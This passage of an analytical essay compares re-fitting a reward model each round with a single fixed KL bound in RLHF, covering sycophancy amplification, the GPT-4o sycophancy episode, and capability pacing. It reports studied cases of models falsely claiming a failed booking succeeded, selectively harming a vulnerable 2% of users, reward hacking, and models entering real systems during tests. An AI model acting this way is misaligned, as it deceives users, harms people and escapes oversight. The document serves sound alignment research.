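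The proposal depends on evaluating a result being easier than producing it, and on each assistant's task being simpler than the task it helps to evaluate. The assistants also have to cover every important aspect of the result, because the new model may change a neglected aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next model. Wen and colleagues say that most studies of such assistance don't test it on subtle, misleading errors.

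### How a bias passes from round to round

Raters' biases are often milder than these error rates. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Even a mild preference like this can have a large effect once a policy optimizes for it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. Consider a prompt that contains a false claim. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the claim. Optimization changes this share by

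p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over answers that agree with the claim, m₀ is the average over the other answers, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the optimization is weak, this means agreeing answers have a higher average reward. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the starting policy never agrees, so in this idealized setting optimization can amplify agreement but cannot create it.

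Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false claim over one that corrects it 62% of the time. A reward model that perfectly reproduces their choices scores agreeing answers 0.5 points higher. If 20% of the starting policy's answers agree with the claim, one round at λ = 1 raises this share to 29%. With a moving reference policy, the share reaches 75% after five rounds and 97% after ten. With a fixed reference, it stays at 29%. In both cases, r − h is zero throughout, so fresh labels match the reward model in every round and the outcome is stable but poor.

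Re-fitting can also teach the reward model rater errors it had previously missed. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers contains an invented statistic that raters find convincing. A set of 2,000 comparisons, with two answers each, includes only about four such answers, so the first reward model learns little about them. If a later policy invents such statistics in 10% of its answers, the next set includes about 400. The new reward model can then learn accurately that raters like these answers, and optimizing against it produces more of them.

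*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes this problem in simulations where the training reward included unintended bonuses. In one, a robot arm was supposed to reach a target but could earn 50 extra points by keeping its tip in a small hidden region. The researchers fitted a reward model to early experience without such exploits, then froze it for one comparison because "a live reward model would simply fit the hacking bonus".

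With the frozen reward model, agents performed as well as agents trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. They did much worse in another, where the reward model had not learned the intended rule from the early data. In one run of a simulated walking task, the agent exploited the frozen model's errors, and its true performance collapsed. Freezing kept the bonus out of the reward model but left other errors uncorrected. The experiments in the earlier sections mostly favoured re-fitting because their labels were better than the reward model. When the labels are the main source of error, re-fitting can do worse.

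Opryshko and colleagues' method keeps updating the reward model but screens new experience first. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores both resulting policies by the agent's current values and discards the experience if including it would lower the score.

The method worked well across the seven tasks, but it requires initial data without exploits. In the task where the researchers tested it without initial training, it gave no protection. It also can't reject an exploit that the reward model already scores highly. The labels in these tests were rewards from a simulator, so it is uncertain whether the method would work with human judgments.

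*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias towards agreement, because a choice between two answers does not show whether the rater preferred the better answer or the more agreeable one. The argument is convincing for more labels of the same kind, but it does not rule out that better labels would help, since a rater who has just checked the claim may choose differently.

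### Training on users' approval

User feedback costs little to collect and reflects current use, so it is attractive for frequent re-fitting. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

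It is unclear from the account how much of the problem came from the ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. But the account does show how a live test can fail. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Meta had detected a bad version of its chat model in live tests because engagement fell, but OpenAI's test relied heavily on the approval that training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to finding answers that users overrated. A ratio test based on the same raters would have the same weakness.

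In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would react to an answer with a heart. Across ten earlier chat models, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions in live tests. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a combination of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

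In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Han and colleagues also found that optimizing too hard for hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model predicted hearts well, but as a label, hearts were a narrow measure of quality. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation, so a warm goodbye can attract one without making the answer more useful.

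Developers could instead wait for delayed outcomes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This requires an outcome that arrives soon enough to use and that developers can trace to particular answers. Han and colleagues, who measured whether users returned during the second week after their first visit, warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict. If every round had to wait two weeks, 100 rounds would take almost four years. The outcome also has to be closer to the true objective than the immediate rating is, but a user may return because the model flatters them.

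### Fresh feedback in every round

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated training on new feedback several months before the GPT-4o update. In each round, a language model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. The training used these ratings directly, without a separate reward model, so an outdated one could not explain the results.

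At the start, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations where users asked for advice about harmful actions. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when this pleased the user. In another task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

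When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognize them from their descriptions and harm them selectively, while still behaving well with everyone else. The simulations exaggerate some users' reactions, and the researchers acknowledge that one of the four settings was unrealistic. Still, the 2% result means that sound feedback from most users can fail to protect the rest.

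Two remedies worked only partly. Adding examples from safety datasets improved scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but such a filter has to recognize subtle faults as well as obvious ones. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

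Showing users the error message would be a simpler fix for the false bookings. A delayed rating could also work, because travellers eventually find out they have no ticket. But Williams and colleagues cite arguments that rewarding long-term outcomes is risky because it gives a model more incentive to influence users over time. Their attempts to train over longer conversations were too unstable to test this.

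### Audits that stay out of the reward

An audit measures the policy with a source that does not supply its reward, and it can prevent a failure only if its findings can block a release. OpenAI had such a source before the GPT-4o release, because some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the user tests were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to let such judgments block a release even when user tests look good.

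The auditor also has to be more accurate than the label source, at least on the answers that the source overrates. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, showed that correctness had barely improved while students' approval rose. Many tasks have no comparable tests. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but this did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

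Developers can audit the reward model as well as the policy. Shapira and colleagues compare the reward model's scores for answers that agree with a false claim and answers that correct it. They find that agreement often scores higher, and that optimization changes behaviour accordingly. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and addresses only this bias.

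An audit also needs to include the conversations where the policy does harm. If a policy harms only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Publicly available safety tests may include no similar users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Finally, developers have to avoid optimizing against the audit. Keeping audit results out of the reward helps, but repeatedly using them to select versions can have a similar effect to training on them. Suppose a bad version passes an audit 5% of the time by luck. If developers test 50 such versions and release any that pass, they have a 92% chance of releasing at least one.

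## When is a single fixed bound the better choice?

A fixed bound works better when new labels cost too much or arrive only after the damage is done. If raters judge answers well and developers can easily undo mistakes, re-fitting works better because the policy can keep improving as long as new labels arrive.

| | One fixed bound | Small steps with re-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | One batch, before optimization starts | A fresh batch in every round |
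| Guarantee | A worst case for every shift within the radius, if the labels are right | A limit on the damage in each round, and over many rounds only if re-fitting works |
| Room for improvement | Ends at the radius | No fixed end, as long as the labels are better than the proxy |
| Risk before the next labels arrive | Already inside the worst case | The policy exploits whatever the latest fit got wrong |

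Suppose the true values of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy within ρ nats of the starting policy can then raise the average by at most σ√(2ρ). A radius of 0.1 nats allows a gain of up to 0.45σ and, in the earlier example, keeps the share of misjudged answers below 3.7%. Ten rounds of 0.1 nats in the same direction could gain 4.5σ, but the policy would end up 10 nats from its starting point, too far for a single radius to guarantee anything. A fixed bound is therefore most attractive when the starting policy is already good and a modest improvement is enough.

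### The low-stakes argument

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano made a general case for continual retraining in low-stakes situations, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the bad decisions add up to much. Developers then don't have to prepare for every shift in advance, which is the purpose of a fixed bound.

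The formal version uses two quantities. Let s be the most that a single decision can change the expected total value, assuming that the system behaves well ever after. Let ℓ be the latency, the number of decisions from one decision until the system can have learned from it. The goal is that, over T decisions, the system's total value falls short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times

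s · ℓ · √T

An aligned system here is one that pursues the true objective. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Imagine a series of histories. In the first, an aligned system makes every decision. In the next, the actual system makes the first decision and the aligned one makes the rest. Each later history hands one more decision to the actual system, until it makes all of them.
2. Neighbouring histories differ in only one decision, so the value lost between them is the loss from that decision. The total shortfall is the sum of these losses.
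3. If developers can score each decision correctly, they can train the system to reduce exactly these losses. For convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, the theory of online learning proves that gradient descent keeps the sum within a multiple of √T.

The average loss per decision therefore shrinks towards zero. The largest possible loss is s · T, so if the constant is 1, the bound is a fraction ℓ/√T of that loss. With a latency of 100 decisions, the bound is 10% of the largest possible loss after a million decisions and 1% after 100 million.

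The argument has several conditions:

- AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.
- The training signal matches the true value of each decision on average.
- The loss is convex. Neural networks violate this condition, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold if gradient descent can find the aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

The condition on the training signal excludes the failures in the previous section, where raters and the reward model overrated the same answers. Christiano deliberately uses the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and doesn't offer retraining as a solution to that problem. If the labels are biased, the same reasoning can at best bound the shortfall as the raters measure it, and the true loss can grow in proportion to T.

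Low stakes do not make a situation safe either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do great harm there "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

### Harm that comes before the correction

The argument breaks down when harm is irreversible, because s can become very large. Suppose that ordinary decisions matter by at most 1 unit, but one decision, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records, matters by 10,000. Even with a latency of 1, the bound for a million decisions is 10 million units, ten times what all the ordinary decisions could lose together. Retraining may stop the system from deleting records again, but it can't recover the ones already lost.

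Small steps with a re-fitted proxy fail when harm is discovered late, because the latency ℓ runs until a label records the harm, not until the next scheduled re-fitting. A team that re-fits every week but learns of a fault after six months has a latency of six months for that fault. During those months, about 26 rounds of optimization may have made the fault more common.

Harm can also build up within a single round. A widely used model makes the same mistake in many conversations, so an error that does little harm in one conversation can do a great deal over a million conversations before the proxy is next re-fitted. A small step limits how much more common the error can become in that round, but not how much damage each instance does.

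Developers can limit the harm a new policy might do by keeping it in testing, where only raters see its outputs, until those outputs are labeled. This works only if the tests are isolated from outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that entered real outside systems during tests after being told they were in a simulation. One of these cases happened in January, and Anthropic did not identify it until August.

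A KL radius gives little protection against rare disasters. If the starting policy takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, a radius of 0.1 nats allows a policy that takes it in 1.2% of decisions. A cap of 2 on the probability ratio π/π₀ is stricter, because the action can then become at most twice as common, however many rounds the developers run.

The cap has to be set relative to the starting policy. If developers let each round raise any probability by up to 20% relative to the latest policy, an action that began at one in a million could become near-certain after 76 rounds. A fixed bound is therefore better than one that moves with the policy when the harm can't be undone. It still works only if the action is rare under the starting policy, and some actions are dangerous enough that developers should block them outright.

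### What a round costs

Developers need enough labels in every round to show that re-fitting has worked. To be 95% sure that a reward model misjudges fewer than one answer in 1,000, they must check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. With a fixed bound, they need to do this check only once. If they re-fit over 100 rounds and the policy changes each time, they need 100 checks. To be 95% sure that all 100 results are right together, they must check about 7,600 answers per round, or 760,000 in total.

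The ratio test, in which raters judge whether the new policy beats the old one, requires even faster growth in comparisons as steps get smaller. If the new policy wins 60% of comparisons, about 100 are enough to distinguish this from an even split at the usual 95% level. If it wins 51%, about 9,600 are needed. Ten steps with a 51% win rate each add up to about the same improvement as one step with a 60% win rate, but checking all ten takes about 96,000 comparisons. In general, splitting an improvement into k equal steps multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about k³.

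Gains are often small in practice, as with the early versions of Meta's chat model, and labelling gets harder as answers improve. Developers can save labels by testing for improvement only every few rounds, but if a test finds none, they may have to undo several rounds.

Repeated re-fitting also causes delay. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* that people in medicine or robotics have to validate each new policy before it can collect data. They proposed counting how many different policies collect data during training. Standard methods on simulated robots used hundreds to millions of policies.

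Their own method, BREMEN, learned to control four simulated robots from scratch with 5 to 10 such policies, each of which collected 100,000 or 200,000 steps of experience. One round ran as follows:

1. Run the current policy and add its experience to the earlier data.
2. Fit several models that predict how the robot's situation changes after each action.
3. Train a new policy to imitate the one that has just collected the data.
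4. Improve the new policy on experience that the fitted models generate, using steps of at most δ nats.

The proxy here is the set of fitted models, and a policy can exploit their errors by moving to situations the data do not cover. Methods designed for a single fixed dataset often made little progress when repeated in every round. SAC, a standard method, learned from less experience than BREMEN when it could update freely, but it needed 100,000 to 500,000 different policies.

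BREMEN thus takes many small steps between deliveries of fresh data. Matsushima and colleagues bound how far these steps can take the policy from the one that collected the data. The bound on the share of probability that moves is the error from the imitation stage plus

T · √(δ/2)

where T is now the number of steps in the round. With δ at 0.01 nats, this passes 100% after 15 steps, as in the earlier table of accumulated steps. The number of steps per round therefore has to act as a fixed bound of its own.

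The guarantee for true performance is much weaker than the practical results. With a discount of 0.99, a shift of only 0.25% of probability can lower the guaranteed performance by as much as the highest possible total reward, even if the fitted models are perfect on the collected data. The experiments show that a few large rounds can replace many small ones when optimization within each round is cautious. But the simulator always gave correct feedback, and the researchers assumed the reward was known, so the results provide little evidence about faulty raters.

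Later theory of online preference learning also supports using large batches. Under Xiong and colleagues' guarantee for pooled labels, developers can improve accuracy by using larger batches without adding many rounds. But a reward model with thousands of features could still need thousands of rounds before the guarantee applies.

### Combining the two schemes

Developers do not have to choose one scheme outright. Within each round, they can pick the step with the best worst case instead of the highest predicted gain. For a short step of ε nats, the average of any score can change by at most about √(2ε) times the score's standard deviation under the current policy. If the policy takes the best step for the proxy, then approximately

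true gain ≥ (σ_r − σ_e) · √(2ε)

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy's scores and σ_e is that of its errors. When σ_e is larger than σ_r, no step is sure to help, and a robust method leaves the policy where it is.

In the earlier padding example, the policy pads 10% of its answers, and the reward model scores these 0.2 above concise ones and overrates them by 0.4. This makes σ_r 0.06 and σ_e 0.12, so the robust method does not take the step. If re-fitting then lowers the score of padded answers from 1.2 to 0.85, close to their true value of 0.8, σ_r falls to 0.045 and σ_e to 0.015, and the method can safely start to reduce padding.

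Both terms in the formula shrink at the same rate as the steps get shorter, so a shorter step is no more certain to help than a longer one. To make a step more certain to help, the developers have to improve the proxy's fit first. As with the earlier stopping rule, biased labels would make their estimate of σ_e too low.

A limit on the total distance can be added to the limit on each step. One way is to give each round two KL penalties, with weight λ for distance from the latest policy and weight μ for distance from the first:

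E[r_t(x, y)] − λ · KL(π‖π_{t−1}) − μ · KL(π‖π₀)

The exact solution satisfies

log(π_t/π₀) = [r_t + λ · log(π_{t−1}/π₀)] / (λ + μ) + a constant for each prompt

Each round therefore multiplies the influence of all earlier proxies by λ/(λ + μ), so their errors have less and less effect. If no two answers to a prompt differ by more than R in proxy score, the policy stays within R/μ nats of its starting point, no matter how many rounds the developers run.

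In the padding example with both weights at 0.1, the padded share rises to 44% by round five. Re-fitting then corrects the score of padded answers to 0.8, and the share falls to 1.7% by round ten. This is far below the 10% that a moving reference alone would leave, and almost as low as with a fixed reference alone, which would take a much larger step.

The second penalty also helps against errors that fresh labels repeat, such as a bias towards agreement, because it keeps their effect from growing without limit over the rounds. But it limits total distance whether the policy is improving or exploiting errors, so it also caps what the policy can gain from good labels.

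Restarting every round from the first policy, as Wolf and colleagues did in their most robust runs, also limits the total shift, but it requires repeating the whole optimization each time. BREMEN instead restarts from an imitation of the latest policy, so it limits how far the policy moves within a round but not how far it ends up from the first policy.

### Harmful changes at a small distance

All these limits assume that distance is a reasonable guide to risk. Developers usually average the KL divergence over prompts, so a harmful change that affects few prompts adds little to the average.

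Suppose a policy encourages drug use in 1% of conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users, and training raises this to 100% without changing the answers anyone else gets. The KL divergence from the old policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats, for the vulnerable users, but only 0.09 nats on average across all users. A step limit of 0.1 nats on the average would allow this change in a single round. Williams and colleagues saw a model learn to target a group of this size, although they did not report its KL divergence in these terms.

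A harmless change can produce a large KL divergence. If a policy chooses evenly between two synonyms at 100 places in an answer and training makes it always use the same one, the meaning stays the same but the KL divergence is 69 nats. That is more than the total divergence of the best policies in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's comparison. A strict bound on total divergence could therefore block a change of style while allowing a dangerous change of advice.

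Measuring the distance separately for each kind of user would catch the first example if the developers thought to check that group, but it would not solve the problem in general. If a policy leaves the word "not" out of a safety warning 1% of the time, training it to leave the word out every time moves it only 4.6 nats, far less than the synonyms do.

Other measures have similar problems. The change for vulnerable users would be about 2% in total variation. The earth mover's distance can count some changes as larger than others, but someone has to define the distance between two answers. To make harmful changes count as large, developers would need to know which changes are harmful, and they could then use that knowledge to correct the proxy directly.

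### Limits on capability in stages

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed stepwise limits on a different quantity, the capability of AI models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI then published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, but do not say where the first one should be or who would enforce it.

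Like the loop, the proposal requires new evidence before each step. It also needs a measure, as any bound does, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. Developers normally try to lower perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look higher than it needs to be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for limits. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, describes them:

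- **It leaves out reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149). A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **It is easy to game.** Developers could make the loss look worse, for example by changing the end of pretraining, without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so this would cost almost nothing.
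- **It could encourage riskier training.** Developers might make up for a limit on pretraining with more reinforcement learning, which amplifies any flaws in the reward.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force and could use them all at once when it was relaxed, which could make the next step very large. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including tests of whether it can evade monitoring.
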